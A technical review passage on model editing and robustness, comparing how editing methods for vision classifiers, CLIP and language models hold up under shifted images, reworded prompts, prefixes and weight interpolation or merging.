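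Their editing task is easier than the 2021 version because the training pictures include every class in the validation set, so a model never has to apply the edit to a new class. But it is also harder, because they kept combinations where the new texture hides the object.

Most of the methods are designed to make the chosen layer give the same output for the restyled picture as for the original. Brown and colleagues call this output collision.

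| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Rewriting | One layer, by a low-rank update that takes the other stored keys into account |
| Direct low-rank editing | One layer, by a low-rank update learned entirely by gradient descent |
| Local fine-tuning for output collision | All weights in one layer |
| Global fine-tuning for output collision | All layers up to the chosen one |
| Global fine-tuning from a layer forward | The chosen layer and all later ones, using class labels |
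| Full fine-tuning | The whole model |

On the editing task, every method had a negative penalty on both networks. Without the unedited models' drops for comparison, this doesn't show that the edits are unusually fragile.

The way Brown and colleagues chose the edited weights may also make the penalty look slightly worse than it is. They searched over learning rates, tried about ten random starting points for rewriting and direct low-rank editing, and kept the weights with the best accuracy on the clean validation set. The best of many attempts usually scores a little high by chance, and some of that advantage may disappear on shifted images.

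On the editing task, rewriting seems to have lost the least, followed by global fine-tuning for output collision and then global fine-tuning from a layer forward. Brown and colleagues list the three in "increasing order" of penalty, which is ambiguous because the penalties are negative, but elsewhere they call a less negative penalty "smaller". Direct low-rank editing did poorly on both networks, and full fine-tuning showed no common pattern.

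The result on the original task is clearer. On ImageNet-C, VGG16 models edited by rewriting lost less accuracy at every level of corruption than those edited by local fine-tuning for output collision. Both methods change a single layer, so the number of layers edited cannot explain the difference. Rewriting restricts the update to a few directions and tries to avoid those that other inputs use, and either restriction could have helped preserve accuracy.

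Brown and colleagues conclude more broadly that updates with less capacity to change the model can preserve more of its robustness. The abstract of their earlier workshop paper, *Robustness of edited neural networks*, states more firmly that constrained methods that modify less of the model preserve robustness best. In the later paper's experiments with CLIP, however, editing a single layer sometimes did more damage than fine-tuning the whole model, depending on the layer.

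Part of the original-task penalty may simply be lost clean accuracy. The corruptions can also overlap with the edit scope. One of the ImageNet-C corruptions is artificial snow, and one of the eight styles is snowy ground. An edit that makes a model treat snow as something else may well change its answers on snow-corrupted photographs, for better or worse, which is arguably what the edit was meant to do. Separate scores for each corruption would show such cases, which an average over all 19 hides.

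Brown and colleagues disclose that their editing and test images overlap. They took the editing images from the ImageNet validation set, and ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of the same set, so the edited models had already seen versions of some test images. The overlap averaged 0.215% of the validation set and was at most 1.04%, for the concept "person". Even if a model had learned all of those images perfectly, its ImageNet-C accuracy would have risen by at most about one percentage point, and typically by a fifth of a point. Such an increase would hide damage from editing, so it can't explain why the penalties are negative.

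The other flaw affects the ranking more directly. Unlike the published code, their rewriting code subtracted the average key before computing the matrix $C$. This changes which directions the update avoids. They expect the effect to be small because nearby normalisation layers limit the size of the average, but they had not yet measured it. The method that did best on the original task was therefore a close variant of rewriting.

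These penalties for VGG16 and the ViT all come from tests on corrupted images. Brown and colleagues used ImageNet-R for the CLIP experiments. They also list ImageNet-A among their test sets but discuss no results for it. So there is reasonable evidence on how editing affects the classification of blurred or noisy pictures, but much less on paintings or naturally difficult photographs.

### Choosing test images by disagreement

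A corruption test alters ordinary pictures to make them harder to classify. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead searched for natural photographs that a particular model already gets wrong. They used maximum discrepancy competition, which compares two classifiers on a large pool of unlabelled pictures.

They collected the pool from Flickr using ImageNet class names as search terms. The model to be edited was a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. Its opponent had the same architecture, but its developers had first trained it with CLIP's method and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet, which usually makes a model better at handling new data. If $g$ is the weaker model, $h$ the stronger one and $\mathcal U$ the pool, the $i$-th test image is

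$$x^{(i)}=\underset{x\,\in\,\mathcal U\setminus\{x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(i-1)}\}}{\arg\max}\; d\big(g(x),h(x)\big).$$

The distance $d$ counts the steps between the two predicted classes in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. Using this distance makes the search select for serious disagreements over predictions that are near-synonyms. The stronger model's prediction served as the proposed label, which two of the researchers checked. The method saves a great deal of work because nobody has to look through pictures on which the models agree, but it cannot find mistakes that both models share.

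The search produced 2,354 photographs in 16 groups, each for a different mistake by the base model. In one group of 123, the model mistakes volleyball for basketball, and in another it labels bananas as a grocery store. Yang and colleagues added two groups of computer-generated images, one of 860 oil paintings in 22 classes and one of 1,092 objects under stage lighting in 32 classes.

To measure generalization, they edited the model on one image, tested it on all the others in its group, then restored the original weights and repeated this for the next image. The volleyball group alone gives 123 × 122 = 15,006 tests. For the photographs, generalization means correcting the same confusion in other photographs. An edit that merely made the model answer "volleyball" more often would score well, and testing on pictures of real basketball games would be the most direct way to detect this. The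 generated groups are more demanding, because an edit made using one oil painting has to help with paintings of entirely different objects.

To measure locality, Yang and colleagues selected 2,071 images from ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch on which the base model was close to changing its answer. They avoided the full ImageNet validation set because most of its images are too easy to reveal damage. Shifted-image benchmarks are also useful as a source of sensitive locality tests. Because the images were chosen for this sensitivity, the score overstates how many answers would change in ordinary use.

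Most editors corrected the model's prediction on the single image they were given nearly every time, but none achieved both high generalization and high locality. ROME carried over poorly from language models. LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weights, preserved locality but generalized badly. MEND had low locality on the photographs and poor generalization on the generated images.

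Yang and colleagues plot this trade-off between generalization and locality as a curve. Their own editor uses an auxiliary network to pick which weights to change for a given image, then fine-tunes only those. As they reduced the share of weights it could change from 12.4% of the model to 0.83%, locality improved and generalization worsened. Their curve lay above those of the other editors, so their editor generalized best at a given level of locality. A curve allows a fairer comparison than a single point, which can make almost any editor look good on one of the two measures.

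The images expose the weaknesses of one model, so they do not transfer fully to others. When Yang and colleagues tested a smaller ViT, they kept only the images that it also got wrong, which left 65% of the photographs. Anyone who uses the method on a new model should repeat the search. The benchmark also has no corrupted copies of its images, so it can be used to test whether an edit carries over to related pictures, but not to measure how much blur or noise lowers performance on the editing task.

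### Later tests of classifier editors

Yang and colleagues edit the feed-forward blocks in layers 8 to 10. In a trial on 100 volleyball pictures, editing these blocks gave the best trade-off, and fine-tuning the attention parts harmed locality. *Model Editing for Vision Transformers* argues that the attention parts influence predictions more, and its method removes the features of those attention heads that cause an error. Both findings can be true, because a component that strongly influences many predictions may cause an error and still be risky to fine-tune.

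*X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2024 editor on medical images and compared it with the paper's own method. Like AlphaEdit, that method restricts the update to directions that a set of reference images does not use. The table gives the number of errors each editor fixed and the change in accuracy on separate test images, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Test images | 2024 editor: fixed | 2024 editor: accuracy | X-Edit: fixed | X-Edit: accuracy |
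|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs | 17,778 | 3 of 3 | +0.06 | 3 of 3 | +0.23 |
| Blood cells | 3,421 | 12 of 14 | −3.27 | 14 of 14 | −0.36 |
| Retina | 400 | 27 of 38 | −9.25 | 38 of 38 | −0.50 |
| Skin lesions | 2,005 | 77 of 93 | −28.38 | 92 of 93 | −1.00 |
| Liver fibrosis, task 1 | 141 | 6 of 11 | −33.33 | 11 of 11 | −5.68 |
| Liver fibrosis, task 2 | 141 | 1 of 8 | 0.00 | 8 of 8 | −4.25 |

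The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2024 editor, because Yang and colleagues limited their work to one edit at a time. The editor did no harm when it had three errors to fix, but it lost 28 points when it had 93. The liver results are also noisy, since even full retraining lost 11.35 points on the first task. But a hospital would need to correct more than one error, and we evidently can't infer much from the locality of single edits about what happens after dozens.

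X-Edit's protection also has limits. Although its constraint covers the 500 reference images at the edited layers, accuracy on the first liver task fell by 5.68 points, or eight of the 141 test images. The paper gives scanner differences as one reason for editing, but it tests the edited model on the ordinary test sets and not on images from a new scanner.

By late 2026, language models had begun to edit classifiers themselves. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) gave agents such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tools for reading and changing weights, but no gradients. In one task, the agent has to fix a classifier's errors on shifted images, specifically sketches of one class. The score is the share of targeted errors that the edit fixes on new images, minus the share of correct answers elsewhere that it breaks. The two agents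 scored between 0.72 and 0.82 on this task with classifiers trained in the standard way.

Ropinski and Kranz's results show that a low-rank update to one layer can do noticeable harm, at least when that layer feeds directly into the answer. The agents nearly always edited the final layer, and Opus's changes to it were almost exactly rank one. Yet accuracy on the full test sets ended 3 to 4 points below the unedited classifier's, even though the agents had reference images to check for side effects. Ropinski and Kranz did not corrupt their test images, so it is unclear whether robustness fell by more than clean accuracy.

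### Models that read both images and text

When a model answers questions about images, either the image or the wording can shift. *DualEdit* (2025) therefore measures generalization separately for equivalent images and equivalent questions, and locality separately for text alone and for text with images. *MMKE-Bench* (2025) replaces the image with another one of the same person, object or action, a more realistic change than adding blur. *ReasonEdit* (2026) makes the locality test harder by using 100 random questions that the model had answered correctly and another 100 whose wording closely resembles the edits.

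Testing edited vision models only on shifted images can be misleading. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (2025) found that edited models tend to ignore the picture when a question resembles the one used for the edit. A model that ignores the picture entirely would appear perfectly robust to blur. To detect this, the paper pairs edited and unedited questions with random images, matching images or no image, and checks whether the answer depends on what the picture contains.

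For models that also generate images, *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) tests whether a fact edited through text appears in new pictures. Its benchmark has 2,971 edited subjects, and the image prompts do not reveal the new answer. In one version the model draws immediately, and in another it first states the relevant fact in words. Comparing the two can help show whether the model lacks the fact or has it but fails to use it.

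*Beyond Binary Edits Robust Multimodal Knowledge Editing with Adversarial Subspace Alignment* (2026) has the nearest equivalent to ImageNet-C's severity levels. It changes the image and the prompt together by increasing amounts. In its examples, a model edited with WISE sometimes fails to name the target, such as a pizza, while the paper's own method stays consistent. These are individual cases chosen as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often such failures occur.

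## Can mixing old and new weights preserve robustness?

Yang and colleagues drew their curve of generalization against locality by changing how many weights the editor could alter, so they had to redo every edit for each point. Weight interpolation produces a similar curve from one finished edit. If $W$ stands for the original weights and $W'$ for the edited ones, a tester builds models with the weights

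$$W_\alpha=(1-\alpha)W+\alpha W'$$

and runs each of them on both test sets. At $\alpha=0$ this is the original model, and at $\alpha=1$ the edited one. Mixing takes no training, and the mixed model runs as fast as the original.

For a rank-one edit, mixing multiplies the update by $\alpha$, so every key receives $\alpha$ times its usual share. In the toy layer with evenly spread keys, Jordan's output becomes $(1-\alpha,\ \alpha)$, and the model answers "baseball" once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5. Bryant's output is $(1.4-0.8\alpha,\ 0.8\alpha)$, so the model still answers "basketball" for him until $\alpha$ reaches 0.875. An $\alpha$ of 0.7 therefore keeps the edit and undoes the damage to Bryant. It does not fix the reworded name, whose output is $(1.2-0.3\alpha,\ 0.3\alpha)$ and would change to "baseball" only if $\alpha$ were above 2.

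### From robust fine-tuning to patching

CLIP can classify images without training on the task (zero-shot) by comparing each picture with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet and then mixed the old and new weights. They tested the result on ImageNet and five naturally shifted versions of it, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

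| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% | 79.9% |

The equal mix beat both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on all three measures. Since ImageNet is the fine-tuning task, these shifted sets test whether the new skill holds under shift, not how fine-tuning affected the model's other abilities. The editing-task penalty is −17.6 points for the fine-tuned model and −9.9 for the mix. Subtracting the zero-shot model's penalty of −3.2 points gives $E$ values of −14.4 and −6.7. The mix is therefore still more sensitive to shift than the original CLIP, although it is the most accurate of the three on shifted images.

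Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.5$ when nothing else is known about the task. Picking the best $\alpha$ for the shifted sets raised the average on those sets by only half a point, so fixing the value in advance loses little and avoids tuning on the test images. They also found that two fine-tuning runs of a smaller CLIP model, 0.3 points apart on ImageNet, could differ by as much as 8 points under shift, so ordinary accuracy is evidently a poor guide to which run is more robust.

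Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, applied the method to editing. They fine-tuned CLIP on a task it did badly, such as reading digits, and chose $\alpha$ using validation images from both that task and ImageNet. On nine tasks, accuracy rose by 15 to 60 points while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one. They also tested one patch under distribution shift. Patching the model on images with false class names pasted in digitally raised its accuracy on 110 photographs of real handwritten notes by 41 points.

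Larger models were easier to patch, and their weights moved relatively less during fine-tuning. ResNets, an older design, did worse than vision transformers of similar size. Ilharco and colleagues trained a small CLIP model on nine tasks, one after another. Fine-tuning alone lowered its combined accuracy to 4.6 points below the unpatched model's. Interpolating after each task raised it to 11 points above, though some forgetting remained.

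It is less clear whether interpolation gives better models than a gentler edit. Ilharco and colleagues reached about the same trade-off by stopping training early or penalising movement away from the original weights, though each setting required another training run. Under distribution shift, however, Wortsman and colleagues found that no setting of ordinary fine-tuning matched the best mixtures, and that only another form of weight averaging did.

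Interpolation can also show whether an ability lost in fine-tuning is recoverable. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), a CLIP-type model fine-tuned on one bird collection scored 71.6% on a held-out bird test. The halfway mix of old and new weights scored 82.3% on the same test and did no worse than the fine-tuned model on the training collection (91.5% against 91.1%), so much of the lost ability was recoverable from the weights.

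### Effective robustness, with numbers

Ilharco and colleagues protected accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, which does not settle whether the patched model handles blurred ones as well as before. To separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, a tester can use the effective robustness of Taori and colleagues:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{Acc}(f,\tilde D)-\beta\big(\mathrm{Acc}(f,D)\big)$$

Here $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that Taori and colleagues predict for a standard model with ordinary accuracy $x$. They fit a curve to standard models after converting each accuracy $p$ to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and makes the relation between the two accuracies nearly linear.

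The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity the baseline is a line in plain percentages, $\beta(x)=1.2x-50$.

| Model | Ordinary | Shifted | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75% | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Edited in one layer | 70% | 54% | 34% | 20 |
| Edited in all layers | 65% | 46% | 28% | 18 |

On shifted images, the one-layer edit is 8 points more accurate than the full edit. Based on the line, its higher ordinary accuracy accounts for 6 of those points, so only 2 are effective robustness. Compared with the unedited model, the one-layer edit lost 6 points under shift, exactly what the line predicts from its loss of ordinary accuracy.

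All three models are far above the line for ImageNet-trained models, but this is not due to the edits. Zero-shot CLIP already starts well above that line, as Wortsman and colleagues show. The useful quantity for an edited CLIP model is therefore the change, $\rho(f')-\rho(f)$. A positive $\rho$ after the edit may only mean that the edit has not removed all of CLIP's original advantage.

### Editing one layer of CLIP

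Many editing methods change only one layer, and Brown and colleagues combined that restriction with interpolation. Their one-layer interpolation fine-tunes one layer on the new task and then mixes the old and new weights. It otherwise matches Ilharco and colleagues' method, including the default training settings.

The first mixing experiments used VGG16 and the vehicles-on-snow task, after edits to one layer. As $\alpha$ rose, accuracy on the snow pictures generally rose and ImageNet accuracy fell. The trade-off curves bulged outwards, so a mixed model did better than switching at random between the original and edited models would. The same was true of a rank-one edit.

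The main experiments use CLIP ViT-L/14 and three tasks: recognizing handwritten digits (MNIST), recognizing house numbers in street photographs (SVHN), and estimating distances in driving scenes (KITTI). Teaching a model a whole dataset changes it more broadly than correcting one fact or one kind of scene, so these experiments are a borderline case of model editing. The table compares one-layer edits with full fine-tuning, both with interpolation.

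| Task | Better balance of task and ImageNet accuracy | Where some one-layer edits kept more ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Full fine-tuning | α near 1 |
| SVHN | Full fine-tuning | α near 1 |
| KITTI | Some later single layers | Every measured α |

Brown and colleagues draw similar conclusions on ImageNet-R. ImageNet-C accuracy generally fell as $\alpha$ rose, so mixing limited the damage to the original task but did not produce a gain. This differs from Wortsman and colleagues' result because the shifted images here belong to the old task, not the new one. The CLIP curves do not cover corrupted digits or driving scenes, so they don't measure any penalty on the editing tasks.

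The choice of layer mattered a lot. On SVHN, tuning earlier layers worked better than tuning later ones, but on KITTI the layers that beat full fine-tuning were late ones. Some one-layer edits did more damage than full fine-tuning, so Brown and colleagues conclude that the number of weights an edit can change cannot be the only factor. The other factors remain unexplained, so for now a tester has to try several layers.

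### Would the advantage survive a baseline fit?

Brown and colleagues noticed that full fine-tuning had the better balance on MNIST and SVHN, but some one-layer edits had higher ImageNet-C accuracy when $\alpha$ was near 1. They argue that if ImageNet-C accuracy simply followed ImageNet accuracy, full fine-tuning should have been ahead at every $\alpha$. They take the exception as a hint of effective robustness.

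This argument has a gap, because the same $\alpha$ does not mean the same amount of change for each method. Suppose full fine-tuning reaches 99.5% on MNIST and 68% on ImageNet at $\alpha=1$, and 99% and 74% at $\alpha=0.5$. Suppose a one-layer edit reaches 98% and 72% at $\alpha=1$. Full fine-tuning has the better trade-off, since its $\alpha=0.5$ mix beats the one-layer edit on both datasets. But at $\alpha=1$ the one-layer model is 4 points more accurate on ImageNet, so it should also do better on ImageNet-C even if it is no more robust.

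A fairer comparison holds ordinary accuracy fixed. Brown and colleagues plot ImageNet-R accuracy against ImageNet accuracy. In the caption they credit one-layer interpolation with "stand-out effective robustness", but in the discussion they say only that this benefit is possible. They fit no baseline and publish curves instead of tables, so the size of the effect is hard to check.

With a properly fitted line, the comparison between two models would depend mainly on the slope, because the line's height cancels out. In the invented example above, the one-layer edit's 2-point lead grows to 3 points with a slope of 1 and disappears with a slope of 1.6. Taori and colleagues warn that the baseline may depend on properties such as architecture, and Wortsman and colleagues found that zero-shot models follow a different trend from ImageNet-trained ones. A tester should therefore try both trends and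 check whether the ranking holds. A single straight line does not fit results on ImageNet-A, where Taori and colleagues found that the trend bends sharply at the accuracy of the ResNet-50 used to select the images.

Wortsman and colleagues' own result depends much less on the choice of baseline. Their mixed and fine-tuned models differ by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 8.3 on the shifted sets, so a baseline would need a slope of nearly 14 to explain the larger difference. The advantage of one-layer interpolation may well be real for KITTI, where it appeared at every $\alpha$, but so far it is only a plausible interpretation of some curves.

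### Why a straight line works, and when it fails

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging two good sets of weights need not produce a good network. Wortsman and colleagues note that if two networks start from different random weights, mixing their weights gives a model no better than a random classifier. Fine-tuned and edited models, however, start from the original model's weights. According to *USA* (2026), models fine-tuned from a common start tend to lie in a connected region of low loss.

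If the edit is small, a first-order approximation shows what mixing does. With $f(x;W)$ as the vector of class scores,

$$f(x;W_\alpha)\approx(1-\alpha)\,f(x;W)+\alpha\,f(x;W').$$

The mixed model's scores are then roughly a weighted average of the two models' scores, and exactly that if the edit changes only the final layer. Wortsman and colleagues studied this final-layer case and found that the zero-shot model had the larger gap between its top two scores on shifted images, while the fine-tuned model had the larger gap on ImageNet. Each model therefore had more influence on the images it handled better, which helps explain how a mixture can beat both.

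Brown and colleagues connect their curves to monotone linear interpolation, which originally meant that training loss falls steadily along the straight line from a network's random starting weights to its trained ones. For edits, it means that editing accuracy rises and original accuracy falls steadily as $\alpha$ grows. If only the final layer changes and the edit reaches the lowest loss on the line, a convex loss such as cross-entropy must fall all the way to $\alpha=1$, because a convex curve falls until it reaches its lowest point. This does not guarantee that accuracy also changes steadily. Wortsman and colleagues' ImageNet accuracy, for instance, is higher at $\alpha=0.5$ than at $\alpha=1$.

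The pattern can also fail when training succeeds. Brown and colleagues cite 2021 experiments in which it failed, usually after the weights had moved far, and in which using the Adam optimizer reliably caused failure. They suspect that failures are rarer in editing because editors usually limit how far the weights move. If so, interpolation is least reliable after long sequences of edits, which is where repair is most needed.

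Mixed weights that do well on clean images may still be fragile. *SAM-on-the-Curve* (Calatrava, Zhang and Wang, 2026) joined independently trained networks by curved paths through weight space, and compared ordinary low-loss paths with paths where nearby weights also had low loss. On severely blurred images, the network at the midpoint of the second kind of path was up to 6.09 points more accurate. These were not edited models, but the result is a reason to test mixtures on shifted data directly. The paper also recomputed the batch-normalisation statistics (stored averages that rescale each layer's signals) at every point on the path, because mixing the old averages does not give valid ones for the mixed network. These statistics are also worth checking when interpolating an edited ResNet.

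### Interpolating and merging edited language models

In *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a method close to one-layer interpolation on a language model. They fine-tuned the feed-forward block of one layer in Qwen2.5-7B on a sequence of facts, kept only the largest weight changes, and averaged the resulting weights with the original ones.

| Fact set | Edit success, before → after merging | Locality, before → after merging |
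|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 99.8 → 97.0 | 36.7 → 26.4 |
| Recent WikiData facts | 100.0 → 96.6 | 31.9 → 41.6 |
| WikiBio | 99.5 → 96.5 | 64.3 → 75.2 |
| False WikiData facts | 99.1 → 84.0 | 26.4 → 42.0 |

Locality improved on three of the four sets but fell on ZsRE. The fall is odd, because moving back towards the original model should restore that model's answers. The merged model's editing scores on ZsRE all match those that Fu and colleagues list for one training schedule, so the two columns may come from different training runs.

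Merging also raised the score on CoQA, a reading test, from 63.6 to 75.2, slightly above the original model's 72.6. For C-Eval, a Chinese knowledge test, the paper reports incompatible results, with a rise from 79.0 to 79.4 in one table and from 41.6 to 68.4 in another. None of these tests shifts the inputs, so they measure recovered ability rather than recovered robustness.

The false facts lost the most edit success, which suggests that mixing works differently for facts than for images. Wortsman and colleagues' mixture did well on shifted pictures partly because the original CLIP already classified many of them correctly. But an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player is supposed to remove the original model's answer. Moving the weights back towards the original can protect the model's answer about Bryant, but it probably makes the edit weaker on unusual phrasings.

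Other recent comparisons involve broader fine-tuning. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that mixing raised the chance of solving a competition problem in at least one of several attempts. *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) compared interpolation with constraining the updates during training, somewhat as AlphaEdit does. At equal forgetting, a 1.3-billion-parameter model learned slightly more with constrained training, but with three runs per method the differences could be due to chance.

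Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, are more sceptical. They trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model on navigation by reinforcement learning and measured how well it could still count objects. Their own method reached at least 80% on navigation while keeping counting accuracy at 70% or more, which interpolation did not achieve. In their wider experiments, ordinary training cut the counting score by up to 67% while the average over all benchmarks barely changed. They therefore report the mean change over the $k$ worst-affected benchmarks, starting with $k=1$. This measure would also suit edited models, because an $\alpha$ chosen to protect average accuracy can leave one ability badly damaged.

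Merging several finished edits is harder than mixing one with the original. In *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) made 700 edits in each of 12 languages and combined the 12 updates. They scored each model by averaging edit success, generalization, locality and accuracy on one-step consequences. With MEMIT on Llama 3.1, the score was 0% when they added the updates together and 46.2% when they averaged them.

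The toy layer suggests why. If all 12 languages gave Jordan the same key, each update would close the whole gap between basketball and baseball, and their sum would be 12 times too large. Averaging would be right in that case but too weak if the keys differed. Lee and colleagues did better, at 59.6%, by using the keys of all 12 languages to calculate each language's update, then adding the updates. For a single layer, that sum is algebraically the same as one joint MEMIT edit, so it hardly counts as merging finished edits. Editing and testing in one language at a time still did better, at 63.9%.

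Lee and colleagues also multiplied the combined update by a factor $\alpha$. In most settings the best value was slightly above 1, so a step back towards the original model would have lowered the average score. But locality counts for only a quarter of that average, and they did not test the models on shifted inputs.

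## Does an edited fact hold up in ordinary use?

Users may reword a question about an edited fact, ask it in the middle of a conversation or put an instruction before it. These changes are the everyday equivalent of blur in a photograph. The input also shifts when the model writes its own answer, because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. The usual tests of edited language models leave most of this out. They repeat the prompt used for the edit, and many give the model parts of the correct answer.

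An edited model may score lower under realistic conditions because the edit fails when the input changes, or because the earlier test gave the model help that raised its score. Only the first is the kind of robustness failure that shifted-image tests measure.

### Rewording, long contexts and conversations

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) ran an early and broad test of how edits hold up when the prompt changes, in *Is it Possible to Edit Large Language Models Robustly?* They edited CounterFact facts into Llama-2-7B-chat and had the model write out its answers. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer appeared anywhere in the text. The table shows four of their six editors. SERAC keeps edits in an external memory and uses a classifier to decide whether a question concerns one of them. IKE leaves the model unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt with worked demonstrations.

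| Prompt | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Reworded prompt | 74.7% | 78.2% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Fill-in-the-blank question | 66.7% | 73.4% | 1.4% | 97.8% |
| Plain prompt after a long related text | 55.7% | 81.2% | 70.9% | 93.2% |
| Same, with a pronoun for the subject | 21.3% | 39.6% | 5.3% | 83.5% |
| Plain prompt after a dialogue on the topic | 56.7% | 81.6% | 69.8% | 93.6% |

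SERAC handles rewording almost perfectly, but its performance drops sharply on fill-in-the-blank questions because its classifier fails to match them to the edit. Replacing the name with a pronoun hurts ROME and MEMIT most. A pronoun such as "he" has a different key from the name, so the model probably has to carry the new fact over from an earlier mention of the name.

When a pronoun replaces the name, most of the loss in new answers seems specific to the edited facts rather than due to a general difficulty with pronouns. MEMIT's rate of new answers fell by 42 points and ROME's by 34. Ma and colleagues do not list the unedited model's scores for these prompts, but their MEND results can stand in for them, since MEND left the preference for old answers about as strong as before. MEND's rate of old answers fell by only 5 points (42.7% to 37.7%) with the same change.

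They also had GPT-4 question a MEMIT-edited Llama-2 about 50 successfully edited facts, for up to five turns each. In 38% of the conversations, the model gave the new answer and later went back to the old one. In another 22%, it took back the new answer without returning to the old one. One edit made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, and the model became confused when the conversation reached Dawkins's work as a biologist. GPT-4 had instructions to probe the edited fact, so casual users would probably see fewer reversals. With 50 conversations, the standard error on the 38% is about 7 points.

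Popular facts were harder to edit robustly. Ma and colleagues measured popularity by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, the subject's number of links in the Wikidata knowledge graph, and the number of paths between subject and object in that graph. Edit success for popular facts stayed high on plain prompts. On reworded prompts, it was about 14, 21 and 9 points below average on the three measures, respectively, for ROME, and 11, 13 and 7 points below for MEMIT. Standard editing benchmarks under-represent the facts that people are most likely to ask about. Many subjects in CounterFact and zsRE get a few hundred or a few thousand page views a month, while TriviaQA, an ordinary trivia benchmark, has more subjects with tens of thousands.

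### A few words in front of the question

Added text can do harm even if it is short or unrelated. *EAMET* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used MEMIT to edit 200 CounterFact facts and then put prefixes of different lengths before the prompt.

| Model | No prefix | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 98.5% | 84.2% | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 99.5% | 90.4% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

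On LLaMA2, the first five prefix tokens lowered the score by 14 points, and the next 45 lowered it by only 7 more. In a separate comparison with prefixes of up to 200 tokens, MEMIT's score fell to 66.5% on LLaMA2 and 82.3% on DeepSeek, while scores on Qwen2.5-7B dropped little with any editor. A test with one short prefix would therefore detect much of the problem, but not all of it.

Dai and colleagues trace the failures to interference between facts that an editor writes at the same time. In the single-edit formula, a key receives a share of one gap between the old and the new value. With $N$ edits, the key $k_i$ receives shares of all the gaps $r_j$, and the error for fact $i$ is

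$$e_i=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\beta_{ij}\,r_j-r_i.$$

The error is zero if $\beta_{ii}=1$ and all the other shares are 0. If two facts have similar keys, each also receives part of the other's gap, which does little harm if the gaps are similar too. The paper's misalignment score measures how much the pattern of similarities among the gaps differs from the pattern among the keys. Its editor, EAMET, chooses new values that keep the two patterns close.

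On LLaMA2 with a 50-token prefix, the ten facts with the lowest misalignment reached 90%, and the ten with the highest reached 45%. Only three of the 200 facts failed without a prefix, so at least seven of the worst ten must have worked without one. The groups are small, but the gap is large. The other evidence, a rise in total misalignment on LLaMA2 from 79 for 200 edits to 554 for 1,000, is less striking than it looks because the second total covers five times as many facts. The average per fact rises only from 0.40 to 0.55.

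In their main comparison, they make 10,000 edits at once, test each prompt with ten different five-token prefixes, and count an edit as successful only if the new answer is the model's top choice. MEMIT scored 93.8% on LLaMA3-8B but 25.0% on LLaMA2-7B, while EAMET scored 93.9% and 89.1%, so the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of editor. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses contexts selected to make the model return to its old answer, which brings its benchmark closer to an adversarial test.

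### Instructions, and several facts about one subject

Someone who edits a model's answer for a company's chief executive may also want to edit its answer for the company's headquarters. ROME-style editors give both facts nearly the same key, so MEMIT-Merge, a variant of MEMIT, finds a single value vector that produces both new answers. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found that models edited this way recall the facts in the original wording but often fail when a user asks for them in an instruction.

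They compare two distances in the space of output vectors. The activation deviation $D$ is how far the edit's contribution moves when the prompt changes:

$$D=\lVert \Delta W\,\tilde k-\Delta W\,k_o\rVert .$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the weight update, $k_o$ the key from the original prompt and $\tilde k$ the key from the new one. For a rank-one edit, $D$ equals the length of the gap multiplied by the share of the edit that the new key loses. The tolerance radius $R$ is the largest amount of random noise one can add to the value vector while the model still answers correctly more than 90% of the time. If $D$ is smaller than $R$, the edit should survive the new wording.

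On 200 samples with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average radius was about 92.9 for isolated edits but only 23.3 for several facts about one subject. The average deviation was about 26.1, just outside the smaller radius. Liu and colleagues found that the training gradients for different facts about the same subject were nearly at right angles. They attribute the small radius to this, because it means that few value vectors can satisfy all the facts at once.

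They blame the large deviation on $C^{-1}$, the correction that is supposed to protect other facts. The keys for a statement, a question and an instruction were very similar before this correction (0.88 to 0.92), but the correction can stretch small differences in directions where keys rarely vary. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix lowered $D$ to about 17.4, which supports their explanation. Their derivation does not. It assumes that $K^{\top}C^{-1}\delta$ is close to zero, where $\delta=\tilde k-k_o$ and the columns of $K$ are the edited keys. With $G$ for the matrix of gaps, however, the deviation is the length of

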